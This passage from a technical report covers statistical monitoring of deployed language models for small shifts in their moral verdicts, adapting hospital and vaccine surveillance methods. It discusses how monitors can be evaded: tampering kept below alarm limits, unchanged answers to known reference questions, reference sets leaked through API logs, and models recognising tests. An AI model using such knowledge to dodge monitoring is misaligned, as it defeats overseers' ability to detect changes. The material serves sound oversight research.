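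Investigating an alert does not easily show whether it was real. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the hospital regulator's files on 154 alerts that it had asked trusts to investigate. Trusts found care they could improve in 69% of these cases and problems with the coding of diagnoses in 50%. In 25%, they thought poor care might have affected patients' outcomes.

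Those figures have no baseline either, because nobody read a matching set of case notes from hospitals without alerts. Staff who read notes because of an alert also expect to find something wrong. An earlier study of case notes, cited by Cecil and colleagues, found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. Repeated alerts for the same condition should have been the most likely to reflect a lasting problem, yet trusts reported poor care in 52% of those cases, compared with 75% for single alerts. The numbers were small, so this difference could be due to chance.

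Anyone who reads a model's answers after an alarm could make the same mistake. Some of the answers will look wrong, but some would have looked wrong at baseline too. A fairer check would mix recent answers with baseline answers and hide the dates from the readers.

Hospitals reviewed 3,856 sets of patient notes because of alerts between 2011 and 2013. This workload helps to explain why a national system uses stricter limits than a single maternity ward. The Imperial team warns that, with limits this strict, a trust without alerts may still have problems with its care.

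### Vaccines: testing when the size of the risk is unknown

In 1998 a new vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States. More than 500,000 infants had received it before the manufacturer withdrew it the following year. Studies found that it raised the risk of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, more than twentyfold in the days after vaccination. The case helped persuade federal agencies that they needed faster warnings (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). The agencies already had the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the vaccination and medical records of millions of health plan members. Its researchers developed a way to test those records every week.

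The researchers began with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares the hypothesis of no extra risk with one specified alternative, such as a doubled risk. They conclude that the risk is higher if the test statistic crosses one limit, and that it is not if it crosses the other. When they tested one new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling, they got opposite answers.

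A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the researchers expect 50 cases of an illness and observe 60. If the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the evidence for a relative risk R is

x ln R − (R − 1)μ

where x is the observed number of cases and μ the expected number. For R = 1.2 the evidence is +0.9, which favours extra risk. For R = 2 it is −8.4, which favours no extra risk by a wide margin. The data fit a 20% increase well, but they are much closer to no increase than to a doubling.

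The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved the problem by letting the data supply R. His *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, uses the ratio x/μ as the estimate, which gives the statistic

x ln(x/μ) − (x − μ)

when x is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, describe how to find the limit by simulation:

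1. Decide how many times to look at the data, and how many cases to expect by each look.
2. Simulate the counts many times, for instance a million, with no extra risk.
3. In each simulation, record the highest value that the statistic reaches at any look.
4. Choose the limit that only 5% of these highest values exceed.

The chance of a false alarm is then 5% over the whole period of surveillance, which must have an end.

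MaxSPRT resembles the generalised likelihood ratio detector, but it always counts from the first vaccination instead of trying every possible change point. That suits a new vaccine, whose effects are present from the start, or a new edition of a model that replaces the old one on a known date. But if a covert shift happens at an unknown moment, old data dilute the new. With a limit of 4, for example, a rise in "permissible" verdicts from 10% to 13% would typically take about 1,000 verdicts to detect if it were present from the start, but about 10,000 if it followed 100,000 verdicts at baseline.

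### When the records change and the risk does not

Before using their system on new vaccines, the Datalink researchers tested it on old data where they knew what to expect. Trials had suggested that the newer vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough caused fewer seizures than the one it replaced, but the system showed the opposite. Recorded seizures had risen as the newer vaccine came into use, most likely because the health plans had improved their data collection over the same years. The expected difference appeared only when the researchers adjusted for this trend.

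The same error can affect moral verdicts whenever a judge model scores the answers. If an update makes the judge more likely to classify hedged answers as approval, the monitored model will appear more lenient on the chart even if its answers have not changed. Because this error is systematic, a larger sample does not remove it and makes the chart more likely to signal. By the earlier delay calculations, a CUSUM tuned to a lasting half-point change would signal one in about two weeks at 1,000 verdicts a day, even if the judge caused all of it.

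Schuemie and colleagues measure systematic error with *negative controls*, which are outcomes that a vaccine almost certainly does not cause. For the 2009 swine flu vaccine they chose 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. A method that works properly should raise an alarm for about 5% of them. The researchers calculated the expected number of cases in two ways. One used rates from the year before the vaccination campaign, and the other compared the weeks after vaccination with other periods in the same people's records.

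| Adjustments | Alarms using the previous year's rates | Alarms using the same people's records |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

When the comparison was with the previous year, correcting for repeated looks with MaxSPRT still left more than three times as many false alarms as intended. The further adjustment, *empirical calibration*, uses the negative controls to estimate the average systematic error and its spread, and builds both into the test. Suppose a study estimates a relative risk of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. In an ordinary test, this would be overwhelming evidence, because the estimate is four standard errors from no effect. If the negative controls show systematic errors with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale, the estimate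 is only 0.9 standard deviations from the value expected from error alone.

A calibrated method misses more real effects because it allows for more error. Calibration also assumes that the error in the comparison of interest is of the same kind as the errors in the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this a leap of faith, but a smaller one than assuming that there is no systematic error.

Monitoring against an old baseline is like using the previous year's rates, which was the comparison with the larger errors. A simple negative control for a judge model would be a fixed collection of stored answers that it scores again every day. The answers never change, so any lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. (Researchers have also compared a language model with itself, a test that a later section describes.)

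### When yesterday's data change

Most sequential tests assume that data from earlier looks stay the same. Medical records often break this assumption, because doctors revise diagnoses and auditors reject claims. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, call it the anchoring assumption and give a small example of how it can fail. Four people fall ill after a vaccination, all within a risk period that makes up a third of the time observed. If the vaccine had no effect, the probability of this would be about 1.2%, low enough for an alarm. A later correction shows that one of the four fell ill outside the risk period. The probability of at least three out of four is 11%, so the corrected data would not have justified the alarm.

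When earlier data are revised, researchers have usually either kept the data as they stood at each look, even if they later prove wrong, or restarted the test. Silva and Maro instead decide in advance how many misclassified cases the test must tolerate, and raise the alarm limit to allow for them. In simulations with no real increase in risk, three such errors raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 18% in a test that made no allowance for them, while a test that allowed for three kept the rate at 4%. The allowance delays detection when the data turn out to be free of these errors. With a doubled risk, the average number of cases needed for an alarm rose from 53 to 78.

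The scores of a model's stored answers can change, for instance when an operator corrects a fault in the judge model. Because the answers themselves stay the same, the operator can rescore all of them and recalculate the chart from the beginning, which is seldom possible with patients. However, each recalculation is another opportunity for the chart to cross its limit by chance.

### Would monitoring have given an earlier warning?

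South Korea vaccinated more than 43 million people against COVID-19 without a sequential monitoring system. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what such a system would have found. They ran MaxSPRT once a month on insurance claims, taken in the order the claims had reached the database. The expected case counts came from 2018 and 2019, and were reduced to allow for recent cases that would not yet have appeared in the claims.

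On 30 September 2021, the test signalled myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA vaccination. By then, 11 people aged 18 to 39 had developed it after their first dose, about seven times the expected number. The Korean authorities recognised the link on 14 March 2022, more than five months later. The test gave no signal for heart attacks, which later studies did not firmly link to the vaccines, or for colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition used as a negative control.

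The five-month lead is probably too generous, because Korean insurance claims can take three months or more to reach researchers. Reports from abroad had also already alerted doctors to myocarditis, which may have led them to diagnose it more often and strengthened the signal. Jeong and colleagues ran separate tests for each age group, vaccine type and dose without correcting for the number of tests, and some signals rested on two cases. A single negative control that gave no signal is much weaker reassurance than the 93 that Schuemie and colleagues used.

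### Waiting for complaints

All the vaccine monitoring described so far is *active surveillance*, in which researchers collect data on everyone in a defined population, whether or not anything went wrong. Passive systems rely on doctors, patients and manufacturers to send in reports. For a language model, the equivalent of a passive system is a collection of user complaints.

Passive reports have no denominator, because nobody reports an uneventful vaccination. Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports, a method called *disproportionality analysis*. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, set out the counts for a given drug and a given side effect:

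| | Reports of this side effect | Reports of other side effects |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| Other drugs | c | d |

A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*, a/(a + b) divided by c/(c + d). A ratio well above one means that the side effect makes up an unusually large part of the drug's reports.

Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026), in *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, applied such methods to pelvic mesh, an implant that left some women with severe chronic pain. Software sorted the free text of Australian reports by topic. By the end of 2017, 77 of 102 reports about pelvic mesh concerned pain, 2.2 times the proportion for other kinds of mesh (45 of 130). When the researchers replayed the reports quarter by quarter, three methods, including MaxSPRT, detected the problem in the second half of 2014, about three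 years before the regulator withdrew the device from use in treating prolapse.

The date of the signal became unstable when the comparison group was all other medical devices instead of other mesh. The software found every pelvic mesh report that clinicians had classed as being about pain, but it also wrongly included 7 of the 32 that they had not. In simulations with realistic error rates, the signal always appeared, although its date varied.

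Pain reports about pelvic mesh jumped from 9 to 26 in a single quarter of 2014. Such a jump can mean more harm or just more reporting, and it is impossible to tell which from the reports alone. Suling and Pigeot note that many side effects go unreported, while media coverage can set off a wave of reports. Complaints about a chatbot probably behave similarly. A news story about a preachy model would bring in complaints about preaching, whereas users who get a slightly too permissive answer may be pleased with it and not complain. A more basic problem is that hardly any individual user can notice a small shift.

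Complaints still help find problems that nobody thought to test for. Passive reports gave the first warning about the rotavirus vaccine. In 2005, reports of a rare nerve disorder after a new meningitis vaccine raised a similar fear. The Datalink was already monitoring that vaccine and found no increase in the disorder, so vaccinations continued while researchers planned a larger study. An operator could likewise use complaints to suggest new questions for the reference set, then measure the model's answers directly.

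### Where a model differs from a patient

A model can answer the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, each time in a fresh conversation, whereas a hospital has to wait for patients and can treat each of them only once. After an alarm, an operator can therefore collect 2,000 new verdicts before changing anything. With that many verdicts, a true share of 13% would be more than four standard errors above the 10% baseline, so regression to the mean is much easier to rule out than it was for the English hospitals. The operator also chooses the questions, knows exactly how many answers there were, and does not have to wait months for insurance claims.

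Hospital charts do have one advantage in that they count the outcomes that matter, such as deaths. A model's answers to reference questions are only indirect evidence of what it tells users. If the model treats reference questions differently from users' questions, its advice to users can change without the chart signalling it.

The methods in this section assume that nobody chooses the shift with the detector in mind. This holds for patients and machine parts. Hospitals have more opportunity to evade detection because they supply the data, and most of those with alerts for heart attacks or sepsis later changed some of their records. But the changes raised the measured risk by 1% to 5%, so they do not look like concealment. Someone who tampers with a model does have a reason to conceal it. They can keep the shift small enough to delay an alarm, or leave the answers to known reference questions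 alone and change the rest.

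## Which questions should the reference set contain?

Detection delay depends mainly on how much evidence each verdict gives, which varies by question. On some questions, a model's verdicts hardly change when its values do, while on others they change when only the order of the answer options changes. A good reference set contains questions on which verdicts change when the model's values change, and seldom for other reasons.

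### Close dilemmas and settled cases

Each dilemma in Huang's study offers two courses of action. One follows a moral rule, and the other breaks it or harms someone for the greater good. Huang calls the second the cost-benefit course and models the probability that a language model chooses it as

p = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's stance, from −1 (firmly for the rule) to +1 (firmly for the cost-benefit course). The width s measures indecision, so when s is small, the verdict flips abruptly as θ passes zero. The offset m is the bias from the question's form, such as a tendency to answer "yes". Its sign is ± because this bias favours the cost-benefit course when "yes" stands for that course and counts against it when "no" does.

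Without such a pull, the tie point is at θ = 0, where p is 50% and the curve is steepest. Two dilemmas illustrate this for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that Huang ran without reasoning. Its fitted s is about 0.23, and its m for yes/no questions is close to zero. Suppose its stance on both dilemmas moves by 0.05 towards the cost-benefit course. The delays below are Brownian approximations for a CUSUM that follows one dilemma and gives one false alarm per 100,000 verdicts.

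| Dilemma | Stance θ | Cost-benefit share before | Share after | Delay, in verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted suicide | +0.02 | 52.2% | 57.6% | 920 |
| Robin Hood | −0.93 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 6,400 |

The close dilemma gives about thirteen times as much evidence per verdict. A reference set of close dilemmas alone would therefore detect a small general shift fastest. (Tests built on such questions, called border inputs, appear in the next section.)

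Settled cases are still worth including, because a visible change in them indicates a larger shift in stance. The stance would have to move by 0.42 for the Robin Hood share to rise from 1.7% to 10%, but by only 0.08 for the same rise on assisted suicide.

A settled case can also reveal a change confined to one subject, such as an edit to the system prompt that makes the model tolerate cheating. Answers to close dilemmas about other subjects would not change. If the model used to excuse cheating in 0.1% of its answers and now does so in 5%, a CUSUM tuned to that change would signal within about 100 verdicts. A rise from 50% to 55% would take about ten times as many verdicts to detect.

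If the operator divides the queries equally between the two dilemmas in the table and scores each against its own baseline, detecting the small general shift takes about 1,500 verdicts instead of 920. The extra verdicts seem worthwhile for covering both kinds of change, especially since a real shift may not move every stance by the same amount.

Which dilemmas are close depends on the model. Huang counted GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning as near its tie point on 17 of 18 dilemmas, and Gemini 3 Flash on only three. The formula also predicts individual questions poorly. Huang used it to predict how strongly the answer word would sway Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas, and sealed the predictions before decoding the yes/no answers. The predicted average was close to the observed one (−0.44 against −0.49), but the correlation across the ten dilemmas was only 0.20. An operator therefore has to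 test each candidate question on the model itself.

Very decisive models have few close dilemmas. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning has an s of about 0.03. If its stance on a dilemma moved from −0.20 to −0.15, the cost-benefit share would rise only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The operator can ask such a model for a rating from 0 to 10, which can move even if the verdict stays the same.

### What else moves a yes/no answer

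Close dilemmas are also the most sensitive to the form of the question, because θ and m enter the formula together. Huang tried to separate them with 1,353,104 calls to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, mostly in July and August 2026. The 20 dilemmas concern sacrificing people, failing to act, redistribution and assisted dying. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about veterinary decisions, so the main results cover the other 18.

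Huang first measured each stance without yes/no questions. The model rated how acceptable each of two courses was, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction, the wording and the course being rated. θ is the difference between the two courses' average ratings. Estimates from different versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale two units long, so the ratings are fairly consistent, though not exact.

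A model may answer "yes" to a yes/no question because it approves of the action, favors the word "yes", or favors whichever option is printed first. Huang separated the last two by asking both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", each with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first. Further questions replaced the words with labels such as A and B and varied which label meant "yes". These exposed a preference for affirmative verdicts, whatever the word or label.

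Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias. With "yes" printed first, it chose the cost-benefit course 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant that course than when "no" did. The answer word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for 21. The exact size is uncertain because Huang could decode complete sets of answers for only 43% of the planned comparisons on this model. All 23 configurations showed at least one bias whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after a correction for multiple comparisons that also ignored very small effects.

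GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning would have passed a simpler check, because swapping "approve" and "oppose" changed its choices by only 8 points, within the margin of error. With the labels A and B, however, its preference for affirmative verdicts was +0.42, meaning about 71% of its answers were affirmative, compared with 50% if its answers had been consistent. This figure depends on the wording, as it fell to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of exchanging one verb.

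Free text avoids most of these problems. Huang had the models state in their own words what they would do, then used judge models from two families to classify the decisions. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. Their classifications matched on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and were never opposite. The stances inferred this way had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings across 21 configurations. But free text costs more per answer and makes the monitor depend on a judge model, which can itself change.

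A constant bias is harmless in monitoring because it affects the baseline and the new verdicts equally, but a change in the bias or the mix of questions can distort the comparison. If the proportion of "approve" questions put to Sonnet 4.5 rose from 50% to 60%, its cost-benefit share would fall by about nine points even though the model had not changed. Each day's batch should therefore contain every form in the same proportions.

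A change in decisiveness has a similar effect. In one open-weight Qwen model, turning on reasoning reduced s from 0.27 to 0.145. If the stance stayed at −0.4, this would reduce the cost-benefit share from 19% to 6%.

A model's stance can also change while its rate of choosing one course stays the same. For example, a model with s = 0.23, a stance of zero and a liking for "yes" of m = 0.1 chooses the cost-benefit course 61% of the time when "yes" stands for that course. If the stance then rises to 0.1 and the liking for "yes" disappears, the rate is still 61%. On the mirrored question, however, the rate rises from 39% to 61%. The average of the two forms rises from 50% to 61%, which makes it a better quantity to chart than either form alone.

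### Seven weeks under one name

Huang's supplement shows that such biases do change in a deployed model. Between June and August 2026, the option-order bias in Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning shrank by 48%, from −0.176 to −0.091. The combined yes/no bias on the same questions was −0.273 both times. The model's name had not changed, and Anthropic documents that name as referring to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic also says that the surrounding systems, such as routing and safety classifiers, can change, but Huang could not establish which of them had.

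For comparison, Huang sent identical prompts to three other model configurations on two occasions:

| Model | Time between runs | Identical answers | Change in average stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3–14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

One in seven of Luna's answers differed, but its average stance hardly changed because the differences cancelled out. The change of 0.085 in Sonnet 4.6 is twelve times the largest change in the table, though the comparison is rough because it involves different models, shorter periods and a different quantity. The Sonnet figure also rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons found similar drops of 41% to 48%. The change was in how the model responded to the layout of the question, so it is not evidence that the model's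 moral views changed.

Over the same weeks, Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse the two veterinary dilemmas. Dropping refusals from the average can create an apparent shift. If 20 questions average 50% approval and the model starts refusing one that used to get 80%, the average of the other 19 is 48.4%. Charting refusals as a separate outcome is safer.

### Which values to cover, and on how many charts

Huang's dilemmas all test the choice between following rules and weighing consequences. A model could become less honest, or more careless with private information, without changing its answers to any of them. *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues, 2025) covers fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment. There is no complete list of values to copy, so an operator might start with the subjects users ask the model for advice about and add those where a change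 would do the most harm.

The operator should track each value in the reference set separately, because an overall score can hide changes in individual values. Kaplan found that a score averaged over seven dimensions of behaviour stayed flat while two of them moved. *Who Drifted* (2026), a method for monitoring judge models, keeps a separate baseline for each scoring criterion. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. If approval rises by three points on questions about honesty and falls by three on an equal number about end-of-life care, the average does not change.

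Running a few charts alongside a pooled chart is a reasonable compromise. If an operator divides 1,000 verdicts a day among five areas and accepts one false alarm per 100 days from the five charts together, a rise from 10% to 13% in one area takes about 5.5 days to detect, compared with 11 days on a pooled chart and the 22 days calculated earlier for twenty topics.

### Paraphrases are not new questions

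Paraphrasing is a cheap way to enlarge a reference set, and it prevents a result from depending on one turn of phrase. But paraphrases of a question tend to get the same answer, so they contain less information than separate questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction. If each question has k versions and their answers have correlation ρ, the number of independent answers is roughly the total divided by

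1 + (k − 1)ρ

Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, written by another language model, and found that correlation between answers to paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At worst, 180 paraphrases of 30 questions therefore gave about as much information as 60 independent answers. In simulations with related groups of questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that standard errors were 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those calculated by ignoring the groups.

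Repeating questions cannot make up for having too few. Suppose a shift averages three points but varies from question to question with a standard deviation of ten. With 18 questions, the estimate of the average shift has a standard error of 2.4 points, however often the operator repeats them. With 200 questions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. For this reason, Huang treats the dilemma as the unit of analysis, so the 1.35 million calls count as at most 18 independent cases. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering.

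The problem is smaller for raising an alarm, because paraphrases drawn at random and asked in fresh conversations can still give independent verdicts. Sending all six paraphrases together would make neighbouring verdicts similar and cause extra false alarms, unless the chart treated the six verdicts' average as one observation.

### Realistic or test-like wording

Short dilemmas with fixed answer options are easy to score, but they look like tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that six open-weight models represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. Given one random prompt of each kind, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

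A question's wording affects whether models recognize it as a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that text in the style of AI researchers raised the models' estimated probability of being in a test by 13% to 27%. Even when the system prompt described a real deployment and the text was ordinary, the probability stayed between 15% and 55%.

A model's ability to recognise test questions does not necessarily distort monitoring. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for looking like a test, but on one set of 30 questions, answers to the more test-like ones drifted no more or less than answers to the others. If recognition always affected answers in the same way, its effect would cancel in a comparison with the baseline, but not if a new version became better at recognising tests or if a shift affected only conversations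 that looked real.

Adding realistic detail is harder than it sounds, because the detail can change the moral question. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, start with a request for advice on settling a workplace dispute fairly. In the stressed version the user has five minutes to decide, one party is a close friend, and the manager expects support for that friend. Loyalty now matters as well as fairness, so the new version needs its own baseline. (Their scores measure toxicity, unsafe advice and refusal rather than moral verdicts.)

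Human reviewers can remove implausible items. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 people with AI experience rated the realism of scenarios at 4.1 out of 5 on average. But a scenario that seems realistic to people may still seem like a test to a model. A more direct method is to remove personal details from real conversations, replay them, and let the current model write the next reply. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes simulations of this kind in which models suspected a test about as often as in real use.

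Some questions will still look like tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that certain high-stakes tasks look like tests because models probably do not yet perform them in practice. An operator could use short dilemmas for the main charts and a smaller set of replayed conversations as a check. If answers shift only in the replayed conversations, the short dilemmas are failing to detect a change.

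### Fixed or rotating, public or secret

Jamshidi and colleagues argue in *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* that fixed datasets cannot track a model's changing behaviour. Their system generates its own scenarios, 500 in the experiment, and adjusts the mix after each cycle. This may uncover problems a fixed set would miss, but it makes small shifts hard to detect. If approval rates varied between questions with a standard deviation of 35 points, two random sets of 500 questions would typically differ in average approval by about 2.2 points even for an unchanged model. Using the same questions each time removes that source of error.

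A weakness of a fixed set is that others can learn it. A provider could train a model on published questions, and someone tampering with a model could leave the answers to those questions unchanged. Huang considers it plausible that the models had already seen the dilemmas in training, since most came word for word from earlier research.

Keeping the questions secret helps only partly, because anyone who monitors through an API sends every question to the provider. With 200 questions and 1,000 queries a day, each question arrives about five times daily, a pattern that is easy to find in the logs. Secrecy protects better against people who cannot read the logs.

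Rotation limits how long a leaked question is useful, but each new question needs a baseline from the model as the operator accepted it. A baseline recorded after a shift would already include the shift. The operator could avoid this by recording baselines for 1,000 questions at the start, using 200 of them, and replacing 50 every three months. The 800 in reserve would last four years.

When questions are public, outsiders can repeat the measurements and object to unfair items. An operator can keep some of that benefit while keeping the current questions private, by publishing retired questions and a cryptographic hash of the current set. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but it lets anyone check later that the text has not been altered. Huang used one to seal the predictions for the ten new dilemmas.

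Running a public and a secret set side by side also tests whether the model treats the public questions differently. At approval rates around 10%, with 10,000 verdicts from each set before and after a suspected change, the difference between the two sets' shifts has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If the secret set shifts two points more than a comparable public set, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

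### Whose verdict is the reference?

A detector compares the model's current answers with its earlier ones, so it can work without the right answers. People need a reference verdict to decide whether to accept the model initially and whether a later shift is an improvement.

Kaplan's rule is to use only questions where no reasonable reviewer would dispute the answer. This works for settled cases, but it excludes most close dilemmas and can leave too little room to measure a shift. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, 97% of baseline replies already had the top score.

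*TenetBench* (2026), a collection of test cases in Russian, takes its standard from professional codes of ethics and ties each case to a particular clause. Reviewers can therefore cite a definite rule, although a code for doctors or lawyers covers little about friendship or voting. The project also fixed its judge model and instructions before collecting human labels. This kept the labels from influencing the judge, but it also means that any error in the instructions persists to the end.

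Another option is to ask the public. Nearly four in five people in an earlier study chose the cost-benefit course on assisted suicide, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna was almost evenly divided. Huang reports such figures as context, not as a target. A majority can be wrong, and it may not include the people a decision affects most.

Human standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied a platform where people compare answers from two models and can vote that both are bad. For 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both bad" votes rose by an average of 1.4 points a month, and 17 of the models appeared to get worse. Subtracting the trend on pairs of other unchanged models reduced the rise to 0.19 points. An operator who asks new reviewers each month could therefore mistake stricter reviewers for a worse model. *Who Drifted* avoids this by collecting human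 labels before monitoring starts and keeping them fixed.

For contested questions, it may be more honest to specify a range than a single correct verdict. A panel could decide that a model should approve in 40% to 60% of its answers on a close dilemma, or that it should set out both sides and decline to choose. The operator would still investigate a change from 45% to 55%, though it would not necessarily be an error. No statistical method can settle who should appoint the panel, but publishing the members' names, reasons and disagreements at least lets users judge the choice.

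### Frozen and rolling baselines

A *frozen baseline* stays as it was when the operator accepted the model. A *rolling baseline* is an average over a recent period, such as the last 30 days, and moves forward every day. Rolling baselines are convenient because they adapt to harmless changes, but they also absorb harmful ones.

Suppose a model's approval rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, or 18 points in a year, and we compare each day's rate with the average of the previous 30 days. That average lags the current rate by 15.5 days, so the gap is never more than 0.78 points. With 1,000 verdicts a day and approval near 10%, one day's average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gap looks like noise. A CUSUM tuned to a three-point rise subtracts an allowance of 1.4 points from each day's gap, so it would keep falling back to zero. Against a frozen baseline of 10%, the same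 CUSUM would signal after about five weeks, when the rate was near 12%.

A rolling baseline is still useful for dating a sudden jump, but it should not be the only baseline. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts*, a guide to control charts, similarly recommends freezing the average and limits during improvement work so that later results have a stable point of comparison.

A frozen baseline sometimes becomes obsolete. *Rebaselining Control Limits*, the manual for a charting tool used in health care, gives the example of a deliberately improved process, for which staff may calculate new limits from data collected after the change. The tool lets a user do this by clicking on a point in the chart. Changing the baseline for a deployed model should require more than a click, because a new baseline makes any existing shift look normal.

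Renewal is legitimate when the operator knows what changed and when (for example, a switch to a new edition) and has examined the new verdicts as thoroughly as the original ones. Neither a run of inconvenient alarms nor a scheduled date is a sufficient reason. Renewing every month without a review would come close to using a rolling baseline.

The operator should also keep the original baseline and report the model's total distance from it. If the operator accepts a two-point rise at each of six renewals, the model has moved by twelve points, and a comparison with any of the newer baselines would not show the full change.

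## How small a shift have tests on language models detected?

Researchers have used two kinds of test to look for small changes in language models. *Change tests* detect any difference in a model's output, whatever its subject, and the most sensitive can detect a single step of fine-tuning. *Value tests* measure how a model behaves on questions about proper conduct. The best-calibrated value test so far detects shifts of about 3 to 11 percentage points and needs hundreds of full answers.

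### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor a model by repeatedly sending it the single letter "x" and requesting one token in return. Each reply shows how likely the top tokens were as well as which token the model drew, so a few replies contain a lot of information.

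These values vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests and may use different processors each time. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability separately over an earlier and a later group of requests, and use the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages as their test statistic. To check whether the difference is more than noise, they shuffle the requests between the groups many times and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

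Log-probability tracking was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Its performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The method reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra quiz and 0.670 for a comparison of longer replies. At GPT-4.1's prices, running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the quiz and $146 for the comparison of longer replies. An earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it was spending $5 a day.

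The method detected versions of a model after one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single conversation. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In the smallest Qwen model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one ordinary step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to match the change from one ordinary step.

Log-probability tracking also needs the provider's cooperation. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 23% of responding endpoints returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model served by one provider.) Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable. No provider confirmed a change,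 though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The researchers had no independent record of what had changed, so they counted a difference as a change only if it was large in absolute terms and exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations. The 37 changes are therefore probably real, but the field results are not evidence that the method can detect a single fine-tuning step in a live service.

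### Border inputs

Most APIs return only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes from text alone using *border inputs*, prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

Suppose one token's internal score exceeds another's by Δ and all other tokens score far lower. The model then chooses the first token with probability σ(Δ/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. This is the same S-shaped curve that Huang fitted to moral dilemmas, with temperature in place of indecision. At T = 0.001, two tied tokens each come up half the time, but an update that moves Δ from 0 to 0.01 raises the first token's share to 99.995%. At T = 1, the same update would raise it only to 50.25%. If the first token had already been a full point ahead, the model at T = 0.001 would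 choose it practically every time both before and after the update, so its choices would not reveal the change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change in the weights grows without limit when the top tokens are tied and falls to zero when they are not. Exact ties should be rare, but rounding and hardware noise make them common enough in practice. They tried very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that gave different replies, finding at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. Border inputs for one model are of little use for another, so the operator may have to search again after each change.

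Each check sends five border inputs to the model three times each. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two replies to an input, it will give the same reply all three times in a quarter of cases, so a single border input is weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about one in a thousand.

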